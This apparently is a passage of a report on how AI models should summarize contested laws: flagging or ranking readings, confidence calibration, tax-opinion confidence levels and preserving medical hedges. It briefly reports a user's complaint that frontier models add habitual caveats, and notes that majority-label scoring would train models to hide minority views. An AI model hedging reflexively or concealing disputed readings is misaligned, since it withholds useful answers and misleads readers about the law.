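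An example comes from their later work on the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, an online tool that predates today's chatbots. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues recount it, the tool asks taxpayers a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary", and unusual situations have to fit its prepared categories. A taxpayer may claim a deduction based on the tool's answer and learn only later that courts disagree about the deduction, or that she was never entitled to it.

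Stating one reading of a statute as the rule can mislead even experts. For years, an IRS publication said that people with several retirement accounts could make one tax-free rollover a year from each. (A rollover means taking money out and putting it back into a retirement account within 60 days.) Alvan Bobrow, a tax lawyer, made two withdrawals from different accounts in 2008. In 2014 the Tax Court held that the limit of one a year applied to all his accounts together. The court was free to reject the publication's reading of the statute.

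Blank and Osofsky accept that simple explanations help people understand their taxes and help the government collect them. But the simple version can favor the government or the taxpayer, and readers without an adviser can't tell which. A language model that summarizes tax law from official web pages will probably sound just as certain, because the dispute is already missing from those pages.

### What a reader loses when a model picks one meaning

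Some of the harms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute to ambiguity collapse apply directly to legal summaries.

| Harm | What it means for a summary of a contested law |
|---|---|
| Loss of alternatives | The reader never learns that another reading exists and so can't argue for it. |
| Loss of residuals | Borderline cases seem to fall clearly inside or outside the rule. |
| Normative smuggling | A value judgment looks like a plain report of the text. |
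| Displacement of interpretive authority | The company that built the model in effect settles a question that belongs to a court or an agency. |
| Interpretive lock-in | Other writers and tools copy the summary until its reading becomes the default. |

In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalog to comply with a state law against library books that depict "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a classic borderline case under such a law. If the model only answers yes or no, a librarian can't see that the case is borderline. A few words on why it could go either way would be more useful.

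Lock-in is a familiar problem in law, because one court's interpretation constrains later courts. Judges limit this by deciding no more than a case requires, and sometimes by declining to decide. A summary writer can similarly keep the statute's own words wherever the reader doesn't need the point resolved. This is especially sensible for a bill that legislators are still negotiating. If they agreed on a vague phrase because each side could live with it, a summary that gives the phrase one meaning could undo the agreement.

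Models often have to choose between readings, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues object only when the choice causes one of the harms they list. This suggests that a practical test for a summary is whether the reader would act differently after learning of the other reading. A student who wants the gist of a long privacy law might not, but a company about to build a system under that law probably would.

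### Flagging a dispute and leaving it to others

Flagging a dispute leaves the choice of reading to people who can be held accountable for it, whereas nobody can appeal against a summary. A judge who picks a reading signs an opinion and gives reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision. An agency that picks one may have to defend it in court.

An argument by Grimmelmann and colleagues about judicial opinions supports this division of labor. They argue that people accept an opinion as legitimate because they take it as a record of a judge working from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can produce text that reads just as well without doing that work, so a persuasive explanation is poor evidence that the reading behind it is sound. They object to using models to interpret law for courts and are more optimistic about other kinds of legal work. Their argument is still a reason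 against letting a model choose the reading for a summary just because its explanation sounds convincing.

Flagging also replaces an interpretive claim with a factual one. A reader can look up the decisions to check whether courts disagree about bond hearings. A model with access to a legal database can probably report that disagreement correctly without taking a view on which side is right.

The usual complaint about flagging several readings is that it lets the writer avoid judging between them. A model that calls everything contested will mostly avoid obvious mistakes but will seldom help anyone. Horn (2026) complained in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models* that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models add caveats out of habit, even when the right answer is simply yes or no. This is one user's impression, and Horn was not writing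 about law, but a reader who sees the same caveat on every passage will soon stop noticing it, even where the dispute is real.

Flagging several readings can also create false balance. In the detention dispute, a writer who says only that courts disagree is correct but leaves out how lopsided the split is. If the writer adds how many courts are on each side, they have begun to rank the readings.

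Flagging several readings is not completely neutral either, because someone has to decide which readings to mention, which comes first and how to word them. The threshold of support described in the previous section helps in choosing which to mention. The summary can describe each reading in terms that its supporters would accept.

### Ranking the readings

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that by "the law" he meant predictions of what courts will do. He was thinking of a client who cares nothing for legal theory and wants to know the risk of ending up in court and losing. A summary that flags several readings without ranking them gives this client little help, and one that states a single reading may make the client too confident. Ranking the readings by likelihood gives the client a prediction to act on and a warning that a court may choose a different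 reading.

Consider a lawyer for a detained man in a part of the country where the appeals court has not yet ruled. She needs to know that two readings exist, because she may have to answer the government's. But she also needs to know that most appeals courts have rejected the government's reading, because this affects whether a request for a bond hearing is worth her client's money. Lawyers give this kind of advice every day, often without any numbers. (How to put a probability on a reading is a separate problem.)

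Ranking readings is difficult because the order depends on how the person ranking them thinks judges should interpret law. In Fuller's example of a law against sleeping in railway stations, a strict textualist would rank first the reading under which a dozing passenger is guilty, and a purposivist would rank it last. If a model ranks readings without naming a method, its ranking still reflects some standard, but the reader can't tell which one, and the model's developer may not know either.

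*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* includes an experiment that shows how far a model's answer can move. It used 110 Supreme Court cases in which the majority and a dissent gave opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question. Ten models first answered from the facts and the question alone. They sided with the Court about 91% of the time, with rates from 77% for Qwen3.7-Flash to 97% for Claude Opus 5.

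The researchers then gave each model a profile of a justice's legal philosophy, without the justice's name, and asked how that justice would answer. Another model had written the profile by scoring the justice's earlier opinions on 14 contrasts, such as natural law versus legal positivism.

| Average of ten models | No profile | With the justice's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the Court's answer when the justice was in the majority | 91% | 83% |
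| Gave the dissent's answer when the justice had dissented | 9% | 41% |

Claude Opus 5's answers changed the most among the Claude and GPT models when it was given a profile describing someone's legal philosophy. It gave the dissent's answer in 3% of cases without a profile and in 49% with one. The facts and the legal question were the same, so the profile alone was enough to reverse many of the answers.

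The 91% is harder to interpret. The models may share the Court's approach to law, or they may have memorized who won, since the Court had decided all these cases by June 2025 and the results were probably in their training data. If they memorized the results, their preference for the winning side wouldn't help with a dispute that is still open. A summary writer can't tell from the ranking alone which explanation is right.

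The writer of a summary can rank the readings by something readers can check, such as how many appeals courts have adopted each one, and name that criterion in the summary. This is better than asking a model which reading is "stronger" and printing its answer. If no court has ruled, the writer can explain which reading judges would probably prefer if they keep to the wording, and which if they look to the purpose.

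Even a ranking by decided cases can mislead. In 2000, it would have placed the individual-right reading of the Second Amendment last, eight years before the Supreme Court adopted that reading in *Heller*. Readers would at least have learned that the reading existed.

### What developers and governments ask of models

The companies that train language models have published rules on how the models should handle disagreement, and so has the US government for the models it buys. The rules cover all kinds of questions, so applying them to a contested statute takes some inference.

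OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI revised it on October 29, 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the change. OpenAI says more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. One of the Spec's five core values is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also approach questions objectively by default. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it can take a side when a user asks.

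Newsroom America adds that the request has to be explicit. If a tenant uploads a housing statute and mentions that she is fighting her landlord, the model should not assume that she wants only the reading that favors tenants, because she may need to know what the landlord's lawyer will argue. If she asks for the best argument on her side, the model can write it.

In another passage, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency when it privately decides what a person "really" wants, because it substitutes its own judgment for the person's. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. By the same reasoning, a model shouldn't quietly choose a reading because it predicts the user would agree with it.

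The version this revision replaced, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), was more specific. It called for the strongest arguments for each significant position, with attention in proportion to how widely the position is accepted and how much evidence supports it. For a legal dispute, that comes close to a ranking. The older Spec also said that withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding was a form of lying, unless someone had explicitly instructed the model to withhold it. It warned against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view. Mowshowitz, working from a comparison of the two texts, found the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

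In a medical example from the 2025 version, a user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. OpenAI marked the bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" as a violation. The approved reply names the same condition as the typical cause, mentions other common causes and suggests seeing a doctor if the problem is severe or frequent. In this report's terms, OpenAI preferred ranking several answers to stating one here. The example illustrates a rule that models should give information without definitive advice on medical, legal and financial questions.

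Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to give balanced information on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree. The constitution also treats deliberate vagueness to avoid controversy as a failure of honesty, and it rules out false balance. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI relies more on rules of action and Anthropic more on character. Both approaches allow a model to flag or rank readings of a contested passage, and both discourage it from hiding a serious dispute. Neither guarantees that a model will behave this way, and OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow its Spec.

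In July 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order covering the language models that US federal agencies buy. The Office of Management and Budget issued guidance for agencies that December, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Its truth-seeking principle requires models to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Its ideological neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

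Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025). They must include both principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models, according to a Department of Energy letter (2026).

Conflicting appeals court decisions are reliable information, but they contradict each other, so on a natural reading of the first principle, a federal agency's model should acknowledge a circuit split when it summarizes the statute. The guidance could also be read more narrowly, as covering only factual uncertainty. The second principle gives a reason to disclose how a ranking was made, because users can examine an order based on a stated criterion.

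Lawfare also points out that the guidance requires truthful answers to requests for "factual information or analysis" but leaves unclear how a model should judge whether an analysis is accurate. Its broader claim that language models have no means of determining facts is too strong, since a model with search tools can check whether a court issued a decision. But the narrower objection holds for contested law, because no record can show which reading is accurate when a statute's meaning is unsettled. An agency can therefore test whether a model reports the dispute, but not whether the reading it chooses is right.

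### Three summaries of one GDPR provision

The dispute over a right to an explanation shows what each form costs and what it risks. The following summaries cover Article 15(1)(h) as it stood in December 2017. The first states one reading:

> From May 2018, the GDPR entitles people to ask for information about the logic of important decisions that computers make about them. A company must describe how its system works in general but doesn't have to explain an individual result.

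The second flags the dispute:

> From May 2018, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in important decisions that computers make about them. Scholars disagree about whether this means an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system, and no court has ruled on the question.

The third ranks the readings:

> No court has ruled yet, but the wording and drafting history make it more likely that the GDPR entitles people only to a general description of a system that makes important decisions about them. A less likely but serious reading is that it also entitles them to an explanation of their own result, and a court focused on the law's purpose might prefer that reading.

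The first summary contradicted what the Court of Justice required in 2025. The second went out of date but misled nobody. The third put the losing reading first, although a company that read to the end would have known about the risk. A writer who knew that the Court often relies on a law's purpose might have reversed the order in 2017.

One case can't show which form is best in general. If the Court had ruled the other way, the first summary would have been correct as well as the shortest, at 41 words against 50 for the flag and 63 for the ranking. Nine extra words take up little space when summarizing a single passage, so lack of space is a weak reason to hide an important dispute. It is a stronger reason when a one-page summary has to cover thirty contested passages.

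A summary that stated only one reading also could not have given cautious advice to both a bank and its customers. A bank designing a loan system in 2017 could have protected itself by following the stricter reading, under which customers had a right to an explanation, and preparing to explain individual results. The extra work may well have been worth it, because a breach of Article 15 can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a customer whose loan the bank had refused, the cautious assumption was that this right might not exist, because she could not count on getting an explanation.

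### Matching the form to the reader

The three forms can be combined. A summary can flag a dispute and then give a course of action that is safe on either reading, as the bank's lawyers might have done. In a chatbot, the reader can also ask for more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a control that lets users switch between the model's best guess and a list of alternatives. This saves space, but people who don't know that a passage is contested have no reason to use it. So the best guess should come with at least a short note that alternatives exist.

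In the table below, "close" means that each reading has substantial support, and "lopsided" means that most courts or scholars favor one. The recommendations follow from the arguments above, but nobody has tested them as a set. If two rows apply, the model should follow the one with the higher stakes.

| Reader | Stakes | Closeness of the dispute | Space | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Any | Settled by a court that binds the reader, with no appeal pending | Any | State the binding reading. |
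| Someone who wants the gist of a long law | Low | Lopsided | A few words | State the leading reading, and keep the law's own wording where possible. |
| A member of the public or a journalist | Moderate | Close | One or two sentences | Flag. |
| Someone who has to act soon and has no lawyer | High | Close | A short paragraph | Flag, then give a course that is safe on either reading, if there is one, and suggest legal advice. |
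| Someone whose regional appeals court has ruled, while other courts disagree | High | Settled locally, open nationally | Two or three sentences | State the local rule, then flag the wider dispute. |
| A lawyer or compliance officer | High | Lopsided | A paragraph or more | Rank, naming the criterion and the courts on each side. |
| A judge, legislator or official who will help decide the question | High | Close | A page | Flag, with the best argument for each reading and no order chosen by the model. |
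| Anyone reading about a new law | Moderate or high | Unknown, because no court has ruled | Two or three sentences | Flag, and make clear that no court has ruled. Rank only on a stated criterion. |

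## Putting a confidence on a reading

Some readers, such as a client deciding whether to sue, want to know how likely the leading reading is to win, not just how the readings rank. A language model will usually supply a percentage on request. A figure such as "70% for reading A" is useful only if the reader knows what it is the probability of and someone could check whether such figures are accurate. Both conditions are easy to meet for factual claims but much harder for contested passages.

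### Calibration with an answer key

Suppose a model gives the years in which 100 statutes passed, each with 90% confidence. Someone can look up all 100. If about 90 are right, the model is well calibrated at that level, and if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. A single wrong date is weak evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated model gets about one date in ten wrong at 90% confidence.

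The usual summary measure is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and, in each bin, take the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers. If a bin has an average confidence of 90% and 70% of its answers are correct, its difference is 0.2.

This procedure requires known correct answers. Dates can be checked against the public record, but a live legal dispute, such as the one over tariffs in 2025, has no correct answer to check against until a court settles it. Anyone who assigns a confidence to a reading before then has to choose a benchmark, and the meaning of that confidence depends on the choice.

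### What "70% for reading A" can mean

The confidence number for a reading, A, can be a *court forecast*, the chance that a named court will adopt A. It can be an *expert share*, the proportion of qualified interpreters who hold A. Or it can describe the *strength of the case* for A, a judgment about how well the legal materials support it.

| Meaning | What would test it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
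| Court forecast | Collect many forecasts of 70% and see whether about 70% come true | Courts may take years, or never reach the point |
| Expert share | Survey a defined group of experts | The answer depends on whom the survey includes and how it words the question |
| Strength of the case | Have other lawyers assess the same materials under agreed rules | No later event shows that the number was right |

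A forecast of a court's ruling has to name the court, because an appeals court and the Supreme Court may disagree. It also has to be conditional, because the court may never decide the question. In *Snell*, the trampoline case, the court decided the dispute on another ground, so a forecast about whether it would count the trampoline as "landscaping" would never have proved right or wrong. Forecasters can predict what the court will hold if it decides the question, and leave out the cases in which it doesn't.

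An estimate of the share of experts who favor a reading can be tested sooner, but "experts" could mean judges, law professors or the lawyers who handle such cases every week. The wording of the survey also affects the result, as Farnsworth and colleagues' experiments with law students showed.

Someone who agrees with Dworkin would most want to know how strong the case for a reading is, since he thought a majority of lawyers could be wrong about the law. That strength is also the hardest to express as a percentage. Reviewers can check whether the cited decisions exist and support the argument, and whether two lawyers working separately reach similar assessments. But agreement between the lawyers would show only that the method is consistent.

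The three numbers can differ for the same reading. For example, the share of experts who hold a reading can differ from its chance of winning in court. Suppose 70% of all judges hold A, and a court consists of judges picked at random who vote independently. The chance of a majority for A is about 90% with nine judges and about 78% with three. Real judges aren't picked at random and they influence one another, so this calculation is unsuitable as a forecast.

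### Scoring a forecast when experts disagree

The standard way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the forecast for A, and *y* is 1 when A turns out to be the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the loss is

(*p* − *y*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 loses 0.01 if the answer is A and 0.81 if it is not. (Some versions add the same amount for the other answer, which doubles every figure here.)

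Now suppose that 70% of experts hold A and 30% hold B. One way to score a forecast is to pick experts one at a time and count each one's reading as the answer. A forecast of 0.7 loses 0.09 when the expert holds A and 0.49 when the expert holds B, so its expected loss is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

Suppose 70% of annotators read a passage as "A" and 30% do not, and we score a model's forecast of "A" by squared error. If we score it against each annotator's reading and average the results, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, while a forecast of 0.7, which matches the split, has a lower expected loss of 0.21. If we instead label the passage "A" by majority vote and score forecasts only against that label, the 0.9 forecast does better, with a loss of 0.01 compared with 0.09.

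| Forecast for A | Expected loss against individual experts | Loss against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0 |

If a model's confidence is scored against the majority label, it gets the best score by giving the majority reading complete certainty, even when three in ten experts disagree. A developer who used that score as a reward in training would teach the model to hide the minority view.

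If *q* is the share of experts who hold A, the expected loss against individual experts is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from disagreement among the experts, so no forecaster can remove it. For a 70 to 30 split it is 0.21, a quarter of the 0.84 that the split receives on the DELTA scale. A loss of 0.21 can therefore be the best possible result on a contested passage, though it would be poor on a set of statute dates.

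Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this problem affects real evaluations. They used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs chosen because an initial group of five annotators was divided on them. For each pair, 100 people then judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They compared RoBERTa, an older language model, with an "oracle" that reported the share of people who gave each answer.

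The oracle described human opinion perfectly, yet its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14. Its top answer always matched the majority, so it was 100% accurate, but its average confidence was only about 75%, which made it look badly underconfident by this usual measure.

They then applied temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which looks close to perfect, but the model's average distance from the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction produced fewer very bad estimates, but also fewer that matched the human shares exactly.

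Baan and colleagues suggest comparing the model with the human split on each item. They offer three measures, which would also work for legal readings:

- Distance: how much probability would have to move to turn the model's split into the human one. A forecast of 90 to 10 is 0.2 away from a split of 70 to 30.
- Ranking: whether the model puts the answers in the same order as people do.
- Entropy: whether the model is as undecided as the group, regardless of which answers it prefers.

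The ranking measure would suit a summary that ranks readings without numbers. Unlike the distance measure, it can't detect exaggerated confidence, because it would give a perfect score to a forecast of 90 to 10 when the split is 70 to 30.

All of this requires enough human judgments to estimate the split. Baan and colleagues had a good estimate because they had 100 judgments per sentence pair, but a law firm that asks ten lawyers does not. If the profession is split 70 to 30 in favor of reading A, about 15% of random panels of ten will have no majority for A. ChaosNLI's annotators also judged everyday sentences under strict guidelines, and nobody has collected similar judgments for a large set of disputed statutes.

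*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) warns that shares produced by an algorithm may reflect its biases instead of real human uncertainty. Having a model estimate the missing expert shares carries this risk, which is greater when the shares are used to test models, because a model with the same biases would score well.

### The confidence levels in tax opinions

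American tax lawyers have long graded their confidence in legal readings. A company that plans to claim a doubtful deduction may ask for a written opinion on whether the claim would stand up, partly for protection against a penalty. If someone substantially understates their income tax, the government can add 20% of the underpaid amount. For an individual, "substantially" generally means by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax, whichever is greater.

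Opinions commonly use the words in the table below, only some of which come from the penalty regulations. The percentages in the last column are practitioners' customary rough figures. Except for the 50% line, they have no basis in those regulations and vary from firm to firm.

| Level | Test in the penalty regulations | Customary percentage |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | None | About 90–95% or more |
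| "Should" | None | About 70–80% |
| "More likely than not" | A greater than 50% likelihood that the position would be upheld | Over 50% |
| "Substantial authority" | The supporting authorities are substantial in relation to the contrary ones | About 40% |
| "Reasonable basis" | Significantly better than "not frivolous", and more than merely arguable | About 20–25% |

The two middle levels measure different things. "More likely than not" is a forecast of how a court would rule. An older rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial authority*, referred to a position's chance of being upheld "in litigation". The current one, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Substantial understatement of income tax*, omits those words. It also requires lawyers to ignore the chance that the government never audits the return or never notices the item, so the forecast assumes that somebody challenges the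 position.

"Substantial authority" describes the strength of the legal case for a tax position. A lawyer weighs the authorities on both sides. The Code of Federal Regulations lists the sources that count, including statutes, regulations, court cases and congressional committee reports. Treatises, law journals and the opinions of tax professionals don't count, although the authorities they rely on may. A survey showing that 70% of tax lawyers favored a position would therefore add nothing to its authority.

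The weight of a source depends on its type, its reasoning and how closely its facts match. A decision that reasons from the law to the facts ordinarily carries more weight than one that only states a conclusion, and a private ruling more than ten years old generally carries very little. The taxpayer's belief is irrelevant. A good argument from the statute's text can be enough even if no court has considered it.

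Two opposing positions can both have substantial authority. This is one reason to be cautious about the 40% customarily attached to that standard, since lawyers may decide that a position meets it by weighing sources and add the number afterwards. To check whether the percentages are calibrated, someone would have to record many opinions and follow the positions through the courts. Most positions would never reach court, and those that did would probably be unusually contentious.

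The lower levels have practical uses too. The Tax Adviser explains that a taxpayer may avoid the understatement penalty with only a reasonable basis for a position if the return adequately discloses it. But under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a position that is "merely arguable" doesn't meet the reasonable basis standard.

A summary writer can borrow tax law's practice of defining each level and stating which sources count, but its labels would confuse most readers. To someone outside the field, "the deduction should be allowed" sounds like an opinion about fairness, and few people would guess that "substantial authority" can describe a position more likely to lose than to win.

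### Is there anything to calibrate against?

Grimmelmann and colleagues raise a more basic objection to confidence figures from models, the epistemic gap. A consistent answer may still measure the wrong thing. They compare this to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal to find the sun's surface temperature. A huge, carefully designed survey would give a stable number, but the number would describe what people believe about the sun.

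Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that researchers need an external benchmark that people already accept to validate a model. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude the briefs from 37 Supreme Court cases, and it agreed with the Court in 27. In the other ten, he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that Unikowsky's own judgment then replaces the Court's decisions as the benchmark. A reader who doesn't share that judgment learns nothing about Claude's accuracy.

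Some researchers conclude that no experiment can establish whether a model's interpretation is correct, because nobody has access to a ground truth for legal meaning. In their view, an experiment can show only how well a model's answers match other measurements, such as surveys, dictionaries or judicial opinions. When Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT with a survey of about 2,800 English speakers, three of the four ways of questioning it gave results that differed significantly from the survey's.

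This objection is strong against a percentage for the strength of the case, but much weaker against court forecasts and expert shares, which are claims about what judges will do or what lawyers think. Grimmelmann and colleagues discuss trademark law as an area where surveys work, because the legal question there is largely how consumers understand a name, and a survey of consumers measures that. A survey of lawyers also works, as long as the summary reports the result as lawyers' opinion and not as the meaning of the statute.

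Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply with a benchmark in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real contracts, hid a negotiated clause, and asked people and models to predict its content from the rest of the document. Since the researchers knew the hidden text, they could mark the answers right or wrong.

One of the three contracts was between a booking agency and a rapper, and the other two concerned a law firm's fee and an order for plastic bottles. In the first scenario, the rapper slips and falls, the show is canceled, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gave the agency its commission unless the agency's own gross negligence caused the cancellation. Participants chose among four answers, so a random guess had a 25% chance of being right.

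| Readers | Correct answers across the three contracts |
|---|---|
| 465 members of the public | 55% |
| 48 lawyers and judges | About 59% |
| Six language models, 20 runs each | 88% |

The 77 law students scored slightly above the public, but the differences among the human groups were not statistically significant. The models also did well on 119 further contracts, mostly filed in 2026, choosing the right answer 87% of the time. For two of the models, almost all of these contracts were newer than the training data, so memory can't explain those two models' results.

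Part of this success came from prior information about what contracts usually contain. When the researchers withheld the three original contracts and gave only their titles, the models still got 68% right, and accuracy did not fall for the bottle order or the law firm's fee. When the researchers rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, accuracy fell to 60%. Among the 119 contracts, the models were right about 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial rule, and about 60% when it did not. Arbel and Hoffman treat that last comparison as suggestive because another model had classified the clauses.

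The reported score of 60% is still higher than that of every human group tested, but the people read only the three original contracts, so the scores are for different questions. Nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual clauses.

Agreement among the models was not a reliable sign that a reading was correct either. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. In the bottle case, 84 runs correctly predicted that the buyer had to pay, but none chose the right price, apparently because a different price stood out elsewhere in the contract.

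The experiment answers the objection only for questions about what particular parties agreed to. Arbel and Hoffman accept that it helps little when the parties disagreed and left the point open on purpose, because then there is no shared intention to recover. This limits its value for statutes, which legislators often leave unclear to reach agreement. Arbel and Hoffman think their method might extend to statutes. Hiding a section would test whether a model can predict what Congress wrote, but the tariff dispute was about the meaning of "regulate", a word everyone could see.

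The main results also count correct choices and don't test stated probabilities. Arbel and Hoffman imagine a lawyer giving a court a model's estimate of 87% for one version of a missing term and 11% for another. To calibrate such figures, researchers could hide clauses in hundreds of contracts, record the model's probabilities and score them against the actual text. A judge would need to know that the figures then have a fourth meaning, the chance that the parties would have written a particular term.

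### How readers take words and numbers

A well-calibrated confidence score can still mislead readers who misunderstand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans who regularly used chatbots and showed them answers marked with confidence labels or percentages. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview.

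The chatbot's questions in those interviews were medical. A percentage beside a legal reading could mean any of these things or any of the three described above, so it could confuse readers even more.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 5,151 people saw chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine with different indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. The indicators had a small effect on how people first judged the chatbot, but it disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw. Readers of a legal summary may not learn the right answer for years, if ever, so their first impression could matter more.

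Verbal hedges can change how much people rely on an answer. Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly, mostly because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Legal summaries tend to use the impersonal form, so "The law is unclear" may do little to make readers more cautious. Naming the courts that disagree might work better, but the experiment didn't test that.

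Small differences in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often they did so after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
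| "It's most likely it's" | 84% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between 88% and 92% is too small to matter. The gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is much larger, but few writers would choose carefully between those phrases. "Most likely" also produced far more reliance than a lawyer would intend for a reading with a 60% chance.

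People roughly agree on what many probability words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's review of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, in which different groups mostly gave similar numbers, except for "possible". Other research found that negative expressions produce less precise estimates than positive ones. A writer should therefore avoid calling something "a possible reading" and prefer "the court will probably adopt A" to "the court is unlikely to adopt B".

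*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) summarizes research showing that words often feel more natural to readers, while numbers are less ambiguous. Giving both lets readers use the number to interpret the word. The writer should choose the word from a fixed scale, because models are not good at choosing it. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them pick a phrase from a seven-step scale between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase for the same input, but their choices didn't reliably match the probability, even when the models were given it directly. Most of the models were small, but the nine included GPT-5.4.

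The models did even worse when they had to describe how certain the estimate was. When a summary reports the share of experts who favor a reading, it should give the size of the group rather than rely on a model to convey it with an adjective. Seven lawyers out of ten and 700 out of 1,000 are both 70%, but the first figure could easily change with a different ten lawyers.

The length of an explanation can mislead too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer whether or not it was accurate. If a summary explains A in four sentences and B in one, some readers will be more confident in A than the number beside it supports.

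### A form of words that names the benchmark

A writer who gives a confidence estimate should state who or what the number refers to, the assumptions behind it, when they made it and what they based it on. The following examples return to the GDPR dispute as it stood in December 2017 and use invented figures.

A court forecast:

> If the Court of Justice of the EU interprets Article 15(1)(h), it will probably require only a general description of the system (about a 70% chance). We base this December 2017 estimate on the article's wording and drafting history. No court has ruled yet.

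An expert share:

> Of the 50 data protection lawyers we surveyed in November 2017, 35 (70%) thought that Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general description of the system. The other 15 thought it also requires an explanation of the individual result.

The strength of the case:

> The wording and drafting history favor a general description, while the law's purpose favors an explanation of the individual result. We find the first argument somewhat stronger.

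The last example has no percentage, because no test could show that 70% was a better figure than 60%. A writer who wants a finer scale could define levels of confidence and list the sources that count toward them, as the tax rules do.

The Court of Justice chose the explanation in 2025. The forecaster was wrong this time, but forecasts of 70% should be wrong three times in ten. The ruling doesn't affect the survey's accuracy, since 35 lawyers would still have held that view in 2017. But it settles the legal question, so a later summary should replace all three statements with the ruling.

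If the number comes from a model, the summary should identify it as such and include any record of how the model's earlier forecasts turned out. Without such a record, the number deserves little trust. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite a study in which models reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations. In that situation, a count of court decisions is more informative than a model's percentage.

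## Writing the summary without losing the disagreement

A writer can choose the right form for a contested passage and still lose the disagreement while writing the summary. Doubt recorded in the writer's notes, or in a court opinion that a model is condensing, may disappear as the model rewords and shortens the text. The best measurements of this come from medicine and science. They show how models tend to handle hedged text, but not how often models misreport the law.

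### What happens to "possible" in medical summaries

A doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" may want another scan, but a colleague who reads only "pneumonia" may start treatment. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep words like "possible". A rule-based program searched 1,200 clinical documents and marked 9,184 expressions, each pairing a medical finding with the cue that shows how sure the doctor was. The cues fell into five levels, from "no evidence of" through "likely", "possible" and "unclear" to cues such as "rule out", which mark findings the doctor only wanted checked.

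Three models then summarized the documents for the next clinician. Some prompts contained only the task, while others added several rules, including "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements."

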